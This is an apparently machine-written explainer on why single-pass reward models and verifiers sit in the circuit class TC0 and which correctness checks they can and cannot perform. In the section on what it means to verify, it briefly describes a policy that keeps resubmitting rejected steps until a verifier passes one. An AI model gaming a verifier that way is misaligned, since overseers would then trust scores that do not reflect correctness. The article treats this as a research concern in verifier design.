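# What a single forward pass can verify and what it cannot

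## Reward models, verifiers and the forward pass

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and a response and returns a score for the response. Developers of large language models use these scores where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. When the score measures correctness rather than style or helpfulness, researchers often call the network a verifier. The most common design reads the question and the response once, generates no text, and outputs a single number. That number can track some kinds of correctness perfectly, but for reasons from the theory of parallel computation, it very probably cannot track others, however good the training data.

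*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) groups the uses of reward models by stage. Reinforcement learning uses the score as the reward, adjusting the policy (the model that writes the responses) to make high-scoring responses more likely. After training, the score is used to choose among candidate responses. The simplest method, best-of-N, samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reward models also filter machine-written training data, and they can be used for oversight. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists deciding whether a response is safe to display as one of the jobs that suit single-pass models. These models typically take 10 to 70 milliseconds, compared with half a second to five seconds for a model that writes out its answer.

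### One pass through a transformer

Nearly all of these networks are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which performs two operations. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes both operations in full.

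Attention comes first and mixes the positions. For each position i, the layer computes a relevance score against every position j that i may look at, converts those scores into weights α(i,j) that add up to one, and forms the weighted sum

y(i) = Σ α(i,j) · v(j),

where v(j) is a linear function of the vector at position j. Nowhere else in the layer does information travel between positions. A small feed-forward network then processes each position alone, with the same weights everywhere. Both operations add their result to the vector already there. Hardware can carry out each operation for all positions at once, and only the layers have to wait for one another.

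Each layer has its own learned weights, so engineers fix the number of layers before training, and a longer input does not add more. The two models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have 43 and 61 layers and accept inputs of up to a million tokens. In the larger one, a ten-token question and a book-length document both go through 61 layers. The document takes far more arithmetic, but the extra arithmetic runs in parallel, so the serial depth (the number of steps that must happen one after another however much hardware is available) stays the same. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's formal model, the number of layers is likewise constant, while the input length n may grow without limit.

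A forward pass is one run of the input through all the model's layers. To generate text, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a new token, appends that token to the input and runs again. Generating m tokens therefore takes m passes in sequence, and each pass can use the tokens that earlier passes produced. A chain of thought consists of tokens that a model writes for its own use before its final output. The model's serial depth grows with the length of this chain.

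### The scalar reward model

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and put a linear map in its place:

r(x, y) = w · h.

Here x is the question, y is the response, h is the final-layer vector at the last token of the response, and w is a learned vector of the same length as h. Many implementations add a learned constant b. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe discards the outputs at all other positions. The score is computed from the last token because, in most language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one can attend to the whole response. Anything the score reflects about the response must therefore be in h by the end of the last layer.

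Two training losses dominate. The Bradley–Terry loss works from preferences. Each training example has a question, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the model's implied probability for the human preference is σ(2), about 0.88, and the loss is about 0.13. Scores of 5 and 3 give exactly the same loss as scores of −40 and −42. Only the gap counts, so one could add any amount that depends on the question alone and the loss would not move. Roitman accordingly warns that the absolute score has no probabilistic meaning, and that safety gating may need a separate calibration step on top.

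The other loss is cross-entropy on whether the final answer is right, and a scalar reward model trained this way is an outcome classifier. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the prevalent approach in reasoning domains. The classifier's score σ(r(x, y)) estimates the probability that the response is correct. A correct response contributes −log σ(r) to the loss and an incorrect one −log(1 − σ(r)), so this loss sets an absolute scale, with σ(r) = 1/2 as the natural cut-off. The label depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is labelled correct.

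Some verifiers take their score from a token probability but compute the same kind of function as a reward model. The simplest verifier of Zhang and colleagues appends "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the response and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as its score. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) does much the same for translations of informal statements into logic, and rescales the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to sum to one. The rescaled score is σ((u_yes − u_no) · h), where h is the last vector and u_yes and u_no are the vectors that the language model uses to score the two tokens. This is again a linear map on the last vector, followed by a sigmoid, and it takes a single pass. Such verifiers are often called "generative" because their score comes from a token probability, but they don't generate any text before computing it.

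### Scoring steps, and writing before scoring

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) writes the score for step t as r_t = σ(f(x, s₁…s_t)), where s₁…s_t are the steps so far. The step probabilities are often multiplied to get a single score for the solution, which penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each come to about 0.60. The meaning of a step's score depends on the labels. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for local correctness (whether the step follows) from labels for value (how likely a right final answer is from there). A sound step in a hopeless direction would score high on local correctness and low on value.

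A process reward model usually does no more serial work than an outcome classifier. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that process models may need several passes per response where an outcome model needs one. But these passes do not depend on one another. A single pass over the whole solution can also produce all the step scores, read at the end of each step, because each position's output depends only on the text up to that point. Either way, each score is computed with the serial depth of one pass.

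A reasoning verifier writes out an analysis of the response before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues train one to begin with "Let's verify step by step", check the solution, and end with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes" given everything written so far. Because different analyses of the same response can reach different verdicts, they sample 32 and average the scores. In one of their examples, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for the bundle. The solution takes 20% off $10 rather than $20, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. The outcome classifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. The reasoning verifier recomputed the bundle price in its analysis, and its average score was 0.0015.

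| | Reads | Writes | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, including the outcome classifier | Question and whole response | One number | One |
| Process reward model | Question and response, divided into steps | One number per step | One for all steps, or one per step, independent of each other |
| Reasoning verifier | Question, whole response and its own analysis so far | An analysis, then a verdict | One per token written, in sequence |

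Some models combine features of reward models and reasoning verifiers. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one process model that generates only "correct" or "incorrect" for each step in turn, and another that writes a rationale before each verdict. The first model feeds its own output back into itself, but only one word per step. The second is effectively a reasoning verifier.

Leading developers have moved some of their training away from scalar scores. *DeepSeek-V4* drops the scalar reward model for tasks that are hard to verify and has the policy itself judge responses against written rubrics. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a generative reward model for tasks without a checkable answer. Single-pass scoring remains attractive when volume or speed matters. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify!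 A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, find that it is used mostly on tasks where observable features of the output show whether it is correct.

### What it means to verify

The question "Can this model verify mathematics?" is too vague to answer. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides most of the definitions needed to make it precise. The paper defines a task as a set of questions and, for each question x, a set C(x) of correct responses. A reward model is a verifier with margin δ if, for every question, it scores each correct response at least δ higher than each incorrect one.

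That definition compares only responses to the same question. A model would still qualify if correct responses scored 5 on one question and 2 on another while incorrect ones scored 4 and 1, although no single cut-off separates right from wrong. This is enough for best-of-N, which compares responses to one question, but not for a safety gate that sees one response at a time. The stricter requirement is a single threshold τ for the whole task, such that for every question x and response y, r(x, y) > τ exactly when y belongs to C(x). From here on, "verify" means meeting this stricter requirement. This meaning also matches the objects that theorists study, since Kolaitis and Sengupta define a transformer's yes-or-no output by mapping the last vector to a number, applying σ and accepting at 1/2 or above.

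A reward model that only has to rank answers is still subject to the limits of a single pass. Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and the policy gives only that answer. A reward model that always ranks the correct answer higher has in effect solved the question. It does so with two parallel passes and a final comparison, which together have almost no more serial depth than one pass.

The definition concerns whether suitable weights exist. Whether training finds them is a separate question that is harder to settle by theory alone. The definition also requires success on every input, whereas most benchmarks report an average. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) explain why an average can mislead in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their verifier reads a problem and a partial solution, and answers yes if the latest step is legitimate. A solution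 passes if all its prefixes pass. A low error rate on solutions from a fixed distribution does not protect against a policy that replaces each rejected step and retries until one passes. They therefore also study a stronger goal, in which, on most problems, the verifier accepts no faulty solution at all.

A verifier reads the response as part of its input, so the difficulty of verifying depends on what the policy wrote down, and a claim about what a reward model can verify is incomplete unless it specifies the form of the response. Suppose the question is whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along its edges that visits every vertex exactly once. If the response is only "yes", the verifier has to solve a famously hard problem itself. If the response lists the cycle, the verifier only has to confirm that each vertex appears once and that an edge joins each vertex to the next,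 which Razin and colleagues taught a scalar reward model with one billion parameters to do. The listed cycle is a certificate, meaning extra information that makes a true claim easy to check. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats context that resolves a question as playing the same role. A trace, a response that writes out every intermediate state of a computation or argument, also helps because a checker can examine all the steps at once. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses this to argue that a transformer with a constant number of layers can check a written deduction chain.

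### Circuits and complexity classes

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to determine which of these checking problems can be solved in one forward pass. A circuit is a network of gates without loops. It takes in bits, each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, and the circuit outputs one bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Depth measures running time on a machine with unlimited parallel hardware. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for every input length n requires a family of circuits, one for each n. Complexity classes restrict how size and depth may grow with n. In the classes below, size may grow only polynomially, such as n² or n³ but not 2ⁿ.

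AC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. One example is checking whether a string of bits contains a 1, which takes a single OR gate over the whole string. Adding two binary numbers is also in AC0.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so its circuits can count. Deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s is in TC0 and provably not in AC0. Multiplying two n-bit numbers is also in TC0, and therefore so is checking a claimed product.

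NC1 permits depth that grows with the logarithm of n, but each gate takes at most two inputs. A binary tree of such gates can combine 1,024 bits in ten levels, and doubling the number of bits adds one level. The typical problem is to evaluate a logical formula, such as (A and not B) or (C and D), given a truth value for each letter. NC1 contains TC0, and most theorists believe it is larger. If they are right, constant-depth threshold circuits cannot evaluate arbitrary formulas.

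P is the class of problems that an ordinary step-by-step computer can solve in polynomial time. It includes computing the output of a given circuit on given inputs, because the computer can evaluate the gates in order. Each gate may need the output of the one before, and if there is any problem in P that parallel hardware can't speed up greatly, then it can't speed up this one greatly either.

NP contains the problems whose "yes" instances have certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is deciding whether some choice of truth values makes a given formula true. Finding such a choice may take exponentially long, but anyone given one can check it by evaluating the formula.

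Each class lies inside the next:

AC0 ⊂ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P ⊆ NP.

Only the first of these inclusions is known to be strict. Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question in August 2026. This limits what can be proved about reward models, because transformers with a constant number of layers and realistic numerical precision recognise only problems in TC0. When a checking problem is as hard as anything in NC1 or P, the claim that one forward pass cannot solve it for all input lengths assumes that these classes differ from TC0. Few complexity theorists doubt this assumption, but it has not been proved.

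## Why a forward pass is a shallow circuit

The upper limit on what a reward model can compute in one pass comes from a theorem that Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*. Take a transformer with d layers, and suppose that the vector at each position fits into c·log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and neither c nor d depends on n. Then for every n there is a threshold circuit of polynomial size that computes exactly what the transformer computes on inputs of that length. Its depth is

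3 + (9 + 2s)·d,

where s is the depth of a circuit that adds n numbers, and is itself a constant. For the 61-layer DeepSeek model, this comes to 552 + 122s at every input length.

The assumption about bits is called logarithmic precision. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, so a vector with a few times log n bits can hold a token, its position and pointers to a few other positions, but not a copy of a long input. The model therefore has to spread its work over the positions and do it in parallel, and the proof converts this parallel work into gates.

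### Short inputs: dot products, exponentials and division

Most operations in a transformer layer involve only a few values at a time, and a lookup table can replace any of these operations. A lookup table for any function of k bits can be built as a circuit with one AND gate for each of the 2ᵏ possible inputs. Each AND gate outputs 1 only on its own input, and each output bit is the OR of the gates for the inputs on which it should be 1. Counting the NOT gates that negate input bits, the circuit has depth 3, however complicated the function.

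Such a table is usually far too big, but logarithmic precision keeps its size polynomial in n. When k = c·log₂ n, the table has 2ᵏ = nᶜ rows. With n = 1,024 and c = 2, the function takes 20 bits as input and the table has about a million rows. Doubling n adds two bits and makes the table four times as long.

Before normalisation, the attention weight from position i to position j is exp(q(i)·k(j)/√m), where q(i) and k(j) are linear functions of the two positions' vectors and m is their length. The weight depends on two vectors of c·log n bits each, so one table with about n²ᶜ rows can compute the dot product and the exponential together. The circuit contains a separate copy of the table for every pair of positions, and all the copies run in parallel.

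The softmax then divides each weight by Z(i), the total of the weights over all j. Given Z(i), the division is another short function because it takes one weight, one total and one vector, but computing Z(i) is harder.

### Long inputs: the sum over positions

Z(i) is a sum of n numbers, which together take up n·c·log n bits, so a lookup table for the sum would need exponentially many rows. This is the step that requires threshold gates, which puts transformers in TC0 and not in AC0.

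Merrill and Sabharwal represent each number as m·2ᵉ, with mantissa m and exponent e. The circuit shifts every number into an integer, adds the integers exactly, and truncates the sum to the original format. The shifted integers can be long, but exponents have only O(log n) bits, so the length stays polynomial in n.

Threshold gates can add many integers in a few steps. For example, 1,024 integers can be written in binary, one below another. In each column, one gate tests for at least one 1, another for at least two, and so on. The highest threshold met is the number of 1s in that column. Each count fits in 11 bits, so the counts, written at their columns' place values, can be arranged as 11 integers with the same total as the original 1,024. In general, this step reduces n integers to about log n, which a fixed number of further levels can add.

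Truncating the total loses some accuracy, as it does on real hardware. With a three-bit mantissa, 16 + 3 gives 19, or 10011 in binary. Only the leading three bits, 100, are kept, so the stored result is 16. The circuit reproduces this rounding, so it matches the finite-precision transformer exactly.

### From one layer to the whole network

A layer needs two such sums, one for Z(i) and one for the weighted average of the vectors. Everything else is a lookup table.

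| Operation | What the circuit reads | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight for each pair of positions | Two vectors | 3 |
| Total of the weights, Z(i) | n numbers | s |
| Division by Z(i), multiplication by the vector at j | Three short values | 3 |
| Weighted sum over all j | n vectors | s |
| Feed-forward network, residual connection, layer normalisation | The vectors at one position | 3 |

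The depths add up to 9 + 2s. Attention heads (copies of the attention operation with different weights) run side by side, so having several adds no depth. The initial step, which turns each token and its position into a vector, adds 3 to the depth. Stacking d layers gives the formula above, and since d is a constant, the total depth is too.

The tables are useful for the proof but far too large to build. A vector of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each has 64,000 bits, so its table needs 2⁶⁴⁰⁰⁰ rows, although that number does not grow with n. The result does not depend on the tables, because TC0 also contains the multiplication, repeated addition and division of long numbers, and a truncated power series reduces the exponential to these operations. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) likewise find that transformers remain in TC0 when the width of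 the vectors and the precision both grow polynomially with the input.

A circuit family can contain an unrelated circuit for each input length n, so it can have answers to undecidable problems wired into it. Merrill and Sabharwal rule this out by showing that a single program with only O(log n) memory can print all of their circuits, which makes the family logspace-uniform. This uniformity lets us compare transformers directly with classes such as P and NP, which consist of problems that one program solves at every input length.

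### The score adds no depth

The proof covers a transformer's final vectors. The score r = w·h + b and its comparison with the threshold τ depend only on the last of these vectors, h, which depends on the few vectors that the last feed-forward network takes as input. A single table can therefore map those vectors directly to the bit "r is greater than τ". This table replaces the existing one, so the circuit's depth does not change.

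The same reasoning applies to process reward models and to verifiers that use the probability of "Yes" as their score. Averaging the scores of ten reward models takes ten parallel circuits and one more sum.

Training does not make the circuit deeper either. The Bradley–Terry loss, the cross-entropy loss and any amount of extra data only select the weights, and the weights only change the contents of the tables. A reasoning verifier is different because it conditions on its own previous output, which Merrill and Sabharwal note violates their setup.

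### How the assumptions change the class

Theorists have studied several idealised transformers. Kolaitis and Sengupta collect the main upper bounds, which depend on the type of attention and the precision each model assumes.

| Attention | Precision | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unique hard: copies from the single highest-scoring position | Any, with rational numbers | AC0 |
| Average hard (averages over all highest-scoring positions) or softmax | Constant | AC0 |
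| Average hard or softmax | O(log n) | TC0 |

**Hard attention.** The result in the first row comes from Hahn (2020) and Hao, Angluin and Frank (2022). It holds because a model with unique hard attention never averages. After one layer with one head, a vector depends on two tokens, its own and the one at the position it copied from. After three layers it depends on at most eight. A vector that depends on a constant number of tokens has only polynomially many possible values, so O(log n) bits can identify it even if its entries have unlimited precision. To find the highest-scoring position, the circuit checks for each candidate that no other position beats it. Each check is an AND over n table lookups, so no gate has to count.

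Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that softmax is the only one of the three types of attention widely used in practice, so we can infer little about deployed reward models from the AC0 bound for hard attention.

**Precision.** Constant precision has a similar effect, but because sums stop growing. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a running total of ones gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, use a more general fact: when floating-point numbers are added in increasing order, extra copies of a value stop changing the result after some fixed number of copies. Their transformers can recognise "exactly five a's" but not "more a's than b's".

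Real hardware has constant precision, so every transformer strictly belongs in the second row. Logarithmic precision, the third row, is still the better description at practical lengths, because hardware often accumulates sums in 32 bits, where a running total of ones stops increasing at about 16.8 million, well beyond a million-token input. The third row also allows more computation than the second, so any problem outside TC0 is outside AC0 too. Only infinite precision would invalidate the bound, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that researchers widely regard it as unrealistic.

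**Layer normalisation** rescales a vector to a standard size. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can change a transformer's power drastically, depending on how one models it. It can magnify a difference of size 1/n, such as the change one extra token makes to an average, enough for later layers to act on it. This affects which TC0 problems a transformer can solve but not the upper bound, because normalisation takes a single vector as input and Merrill and Sabharwal include it in the last table of each layer. In the fixed-precision model of Ahvonen and colleagues, it makes no difference.

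The upper bound holds for any position encoding that a program can compute from the token and its index in O(log n) memory. The transformers of Ahvonen and colleagues have no position encodings, so they recognise only properties that do not depend on word order. A verifier of that kind would have to accept both "7 − 5 = 2" and "5 − 7 = 2" or reject both.

A causal mask stops each position from attending to later ones. This removes terms from the sums, so the circuit stays within the same bound. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that masked transformers are provably weaker at recognising languages than unmasked ones, as long as neither generates intermediate tokens. Most reward models are of the weaker kind, because they inherit a mask from the language model they started as.

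### Whether one pass can use all of TC0

The TC0 upper bound does not show that a forward pass can solve every problem in TC0, and a fixed model may well be unable to. Svete and colleagues point out that attention compares about n² pairs of positions per layer, while a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more, and it is unclear where a transformer would do the additional work.

Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof by Li and colleagues that transformers with logarithmic precision capture exactly TC0 if their vectors can be polynomially wide. Svete and colleagues get the same result by appending polynomially many filler tokens to the input. In that setting, a transformer's power depends on its precision and number of layers, not on its width or on whether it uses softmax or average hard attention.

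Merrill and Sabharwal also show that a transformer can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d written in its input. Their construction uses two layers for each level of the circuit, or 2d in total. In the first, each token that names an input to a gate fetches that input's value. In the second, each gate's token averages its input values and compares the average with the gate's threshold. A model with enough layers and suitable weights can therefore run a shallow checking procedure spelled out in its prompt.

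No single-pass verifier can correctly score a correctness property outside TC0 on inputs of every length. A suitable scorer may exist for a property inside TC0, but someone still has to show that a transformer of realistic width can implement the check.

### What the limits assume

The upper bound does not depend on a conjecture, unlike most claims that a particular problem lies outside TC0. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving such a claim would immediately give a limit on transformers. The paper examines whether a model can propagate prerequisites through a deep hierarchy of concepts, but it cannot settle the question for general TC0 circuits.

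The assumption needed to show that a forward pass cannot solve a problem depends on the problem. It is TC0 ≠ NC1 for the hardest problems in NC1, TC0 ≠ P for the hardest in P, and TC0 ≠ NP for the hardest in NP. The first is the strongest and implies the other two. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, formula evaluation would fall within the bound, but the limits on the harder problems would still hold as long as TC0 differed from P.

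Göller and Manuel (2026), in *A Circuit Complexity Trichotomy For Regular Languages*, recall that if TC0 ≠ NC1, then some regular language separates the two classes. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise by reading from left to right. So if the conjecture that the classes differ is right, there is a task that such a machine can perform with a few bits of memory but that no transformer can perform in one pass on inputs of every length, whatever its width and fixed number of layers.

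Existing lower bounds are close to what is needed to separate TC0 from NC1. A depth-D threshold circuit for parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) provably needs about n^(1+c^(−D)) wires, with c about 2.41. A bound of the same form for one of the hardest problems in NC1, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would separate the two classes, but theorists have not found a way to prove one.

These limits concern inputs that grow while the model stays the same. Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a transformer may solve hard problems easily when the input length n is small. Their theorem doesn't specify an input length at which a particular model must begin to fail.

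### The complexity results of late 2026

AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, so any claim that a question is open needs a date. Whether TC0 and NC1 differ was still open on November 3, when Göller and Manuel described a separation as yet to be found. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues results the company had released by October 7, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. Several concern circuits or small memory, but none is about TC0 and NC1.

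Two other results could appear to change the picture. The first is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every n-variable instance of 3-SAT in 2^(δn) steps. 3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses have three literals each. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked its refutation in Lean, a proof language. Ryan Williams of MIT then led an outside effort to understand the result and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) credits both OpenAI and Anthropic with the refutation.

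The strong form of the hypothesis implies the original, so the strong form is false too. Any lower bound for transformers that assumes either form is no longer supported. The TC0 theorem is unaffected because it assumes neither. The conditional limits above are also unaffected because they depend on differences between complexity classes, not on how long satisfiability takes. A faster but still superpolynomial algorithm for 3-SAT is compatible with all of them.

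The second result is VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and then OpenAI proved on November 23. VP contains the polynomials of moderate degree that can be computed by small algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but without the minus signs. Anthropic's proof shows that an algebraic circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n matrix needs at least 2^(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) gates, which grows faster than any polynomial in n.

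Threshold circuits work on bits, and algebraic circuits could be much weaker than circuits that do. The blog Computational Complexity explained on November 24 that VP ≠ VNP does not imply the corresponding statement for Boolean circuits, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes. Even that Boolean statement would only show that the permanent is outside TC0, not how TC0 relates to NC1.

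A proof of P ≠ NP would establish only the weakest of the three assumptions, TC0 ≠ NP, because TC0 lies inside P. It would establish nothing about NC1. Experts disagree about how near such a proof is. Aaronson, who put the probability that P ≠ NP at 96% after the November results, thought a proof might come soon. On December 3, the blog Computational Complexity predicted that neither people nor machines would find one in the blogger's lifetime.

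### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on transformers have been proved. The simplest follow from results showing that transformers with unique hard attention, or with constant precision, are in AC0. Majority and parity are outside AC0, so these transformers cannot compute either one at every input length.

Not all limits on a single forward pass depend on conjecture. For softmax attention with logarithmic precision, one proven limit concerns the permanent of a matrix. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 theorem by Allender that TC0 circuits cannot compute the permanent if they satisfy a stricter uniformity condition than the one Merrill and Sabharwal use. David Chiang later placed log-precision transformers in TC0 under that stricter condition. Together, the two results show that no such transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute permanents of every size in one pass, though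 reward models are rarely asked about permanents.

Chen, Peng and Wu give a different kind of unconditional result in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*. They study decoders, which are transformers with a causal mask, on the task of composing functions. The input lists several functions as tables, and the model must look up a value in the first table, use the result to look up a value in the second, and so on. They prove that a decoder with L layers cannot compose L functions unless the width of its vectors grows polynomially with the length of the input.

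This limit comes from how little information a narrow vector can carry between positions. For any fixed L, the task is still in TC0, because L lookups in a row take only constant depth. The theorem limits a decoder of a given depth and width, and adding layers can remove the obstacle, whereas the TC0 bound applies to every constant depth and to polynomial width.

The theorem covers only masked models. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that similar lower bounds for unmasked transformers would imply new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits of symmetric gates, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. They describe such circuit bounds as a technical breakthrough still to be made. Most reward models are masked, so the theorem applies to their architecture.

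## Which correctness properties are in reach

Whether one forward pass can verify a property depends on the circuit class of the checking problem, which takes both the question and the response as input. The table below sorts eleven checking problems. "Bare" marks a response that states only its conclusion.

NL contains the problems that a machine with O(log n) bits of working memory can solve if it may guess at each step and only one run of guesses has to succeed. It lies between NC1 and P. coNP contains the problems in NP with the yes and no answers swapped, so a typical coNP problem is to decide whether no solution exists. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and very simple circuits can translate every other problem in the class into it. If TC0 circuits could solve a complete problem, they could therefore solve every problem in the class.

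| Claim to check | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The answer equals a reference answer in the prompt | AC0 | Compare position by position, then take one AND |
| A given assignment satisfies a CNF formula | AC0 | Look up each variable, OR within each clause, AND over the clauses |
| A listed tour is a Hamiltonian cycle | AC0 | Each vertex appears exactly once, and an edge joins each vertex to the next |
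| a · b = c | TC0 | Threshold circuits can multiply; compare the product with c |
| The brackets in a string balance | TC0 | Count opening and closing brackets up to every position |
| A linear-programming solution is optimal, with its dual supplied | TC0 | Multiply and add to test the constraints, then compare two totals |
| A nested Boolean formula has a given value (bare) | NC1-complete | An outer operation may need the results of those nested inside it |
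| A sequence of permutations of five objects has a given result (bare) | NC1-complete | Such sequences can evaluate any Boolean formula |
| A directed graph has a path from s to t (bare) | NL-complete | The path may be long, and nothing marks the right branch |
| A program gives a certain output within polynomially many steps (bare) | P-complete | Each step may depend on the one before |
| No assignment satisfies a CNF formula (bare) | coNP-complete | The claim covers exponentially many assignments |

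The results in the first six rows don't depend on any conjecture. The last five problems lie outside TC0 only if TC0 differs from the class in the row. TC0 ≠ NL follows from TC0 ≠ NC1, because NL contains NC1. For coNP, it is enough to assume TC0 ≠ NP, because adding a NOT gate to a circuit for "no assignment works" gives a circuit for "some assignment works".

Theorists are far from proving such separations when each input length may have its own unrelated circuit. The blog Computational Complexity (2025) uses TC0 as a rough model of neural networks and compares trained weights to this length-specific wiring. It points out that nobody has ruled out length-specific TC0 circuits even for NEXP, a class that allows exponentially long certificates and is vastly larger than anything in the table.

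### The checks inside TC0

A CNF formula is an AND of clauses, and each clause is an OR of variables and negated variables. To check an assignment, a circuit can look up the values of all the variables in the formula at once. Take (x or not y) and (y or z) and (not x or not z), with x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0. The first clause holds because x is 1, the second because y is 1 and the third because z is 0. The circuit can check all three clauses at the same time, and a formula with a million clauses would need no more levels of gates. The Hamiltonian-cycle check also runs in parallel. One group of gates tests that every vertex appears, another tests that no two positions hold the same vertex, and a third looks up the edge between each pair of neighbours.

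Matching a reference answer is easiest when equal answers are written the same way. If the verifier should also accept 0.5 for 1/2, it can cross-multiply, and the check stays in TC0. Algebraic expressions are harder. To compare (x + y)² − (x − y)² with 4xy, a verifier can evaluate both at a random point. At x = 3 and y = 5, both give 60. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli et al., 2026) explains that this test rarely errs if the point comes from a large enough set, whereas the best known deterministic algorithms for general arithmetic circuits take exponential time. The random test still has to evaluate both expressions, which takes many sequential steps when they are deeply nested.

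For brackets of a single kind, the string balances if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals agree. With several kinds, the circuit also uses the counts to find each opening bracket's partner and checks that the two are the same kind. In the string ([)], the nesting depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 1, 0. The square bracket opens at depth 2, and the next symbol to bring the depth below 2 is a round bracket, so the string fails even though the counts balance. The circuit can find each opening bracket's partner independently of the others.

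Linear programming maximises a weighted sum under linear constraints. Suppose a response to the problem of maximising 3x₁ + 2x₂ subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ ≤ 3, with neither variable negative, proposes x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, for a total of 11. The verifier can easily check that the constraints hold, but this doesn't show that 11 is the maximum. If the response also gives the multipliers 2 and 1, the verifier can add twice the first constraint to the second and get 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11, so no solution can do better. The multipliers are a solution to the dual problem. In general, when maximising c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, a vector of multipliers y proves that a feasible x is optimal if y ≥ 0, Aᵀy ≥ c and c·x = b·y. Every solvable linear program has such a y.

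Without the dual, optimality is much harder to check. Suppose every entry of b is 0 and the response proposes x = 0. That solution is optimal exactly when some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ c. Deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution is P-complete, so a verifier given only x would have to solve linear programs itself.

For some rows, there is a known way to construct a transformer that does the check, which membership in TC0 alone does not provide. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) describes C-RASP, a programming language whose programs compile directly into masked softmax transformers. C-RASP can express the check for balanced brackets of one kind because it needs only counts and comparisons.

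### Trying every answer at once

In the bare rows, checking an answer is no easier than finding one. This follows from a short argument about functions with few possible answers.

Let f map each question to its correct answer, and suppose that questions of length n have at most p(n) possible answers in all, where p is a polynomial. Suppose also that a constant-depth threshold circuit V accepts a pair (x, y) exactly when y = f(x). Make one copy of V for each possible answer, and wire that answer into the copy. All the copies read the same question x and run side by side, and exactly one of them outputs 1. The k-th bit of the correct answer is then

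f(x)ₖ = OR of V(x, y) over all possible answers y whose k-th bit is 1.

The new circuit has roughly p(n) times as many gates as V and is one level deeper. Its size is still polynomial and its depth still constant, so f is in TC0. The possible answers must be easy to list, so that one simple program can still print the circuits for all n. Conversely, a circuit that computes f can check an answer by comparing it with f(x). So when a function has few possible answers, a shallow circuit can check bare answers exactly when a shallow circuit can compute the function.

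In terms of reward models, the construction is best-of-N with every possible answer among the candidates. A perfect scorer would pick the right one, and no candidate would contain any working. The argument also covers a model that only ranks answers, because threshold circuits can compare all pairs of p(n) scores in parallel and find the highest. The earlier yes-or-no case is the special case with two candidates.

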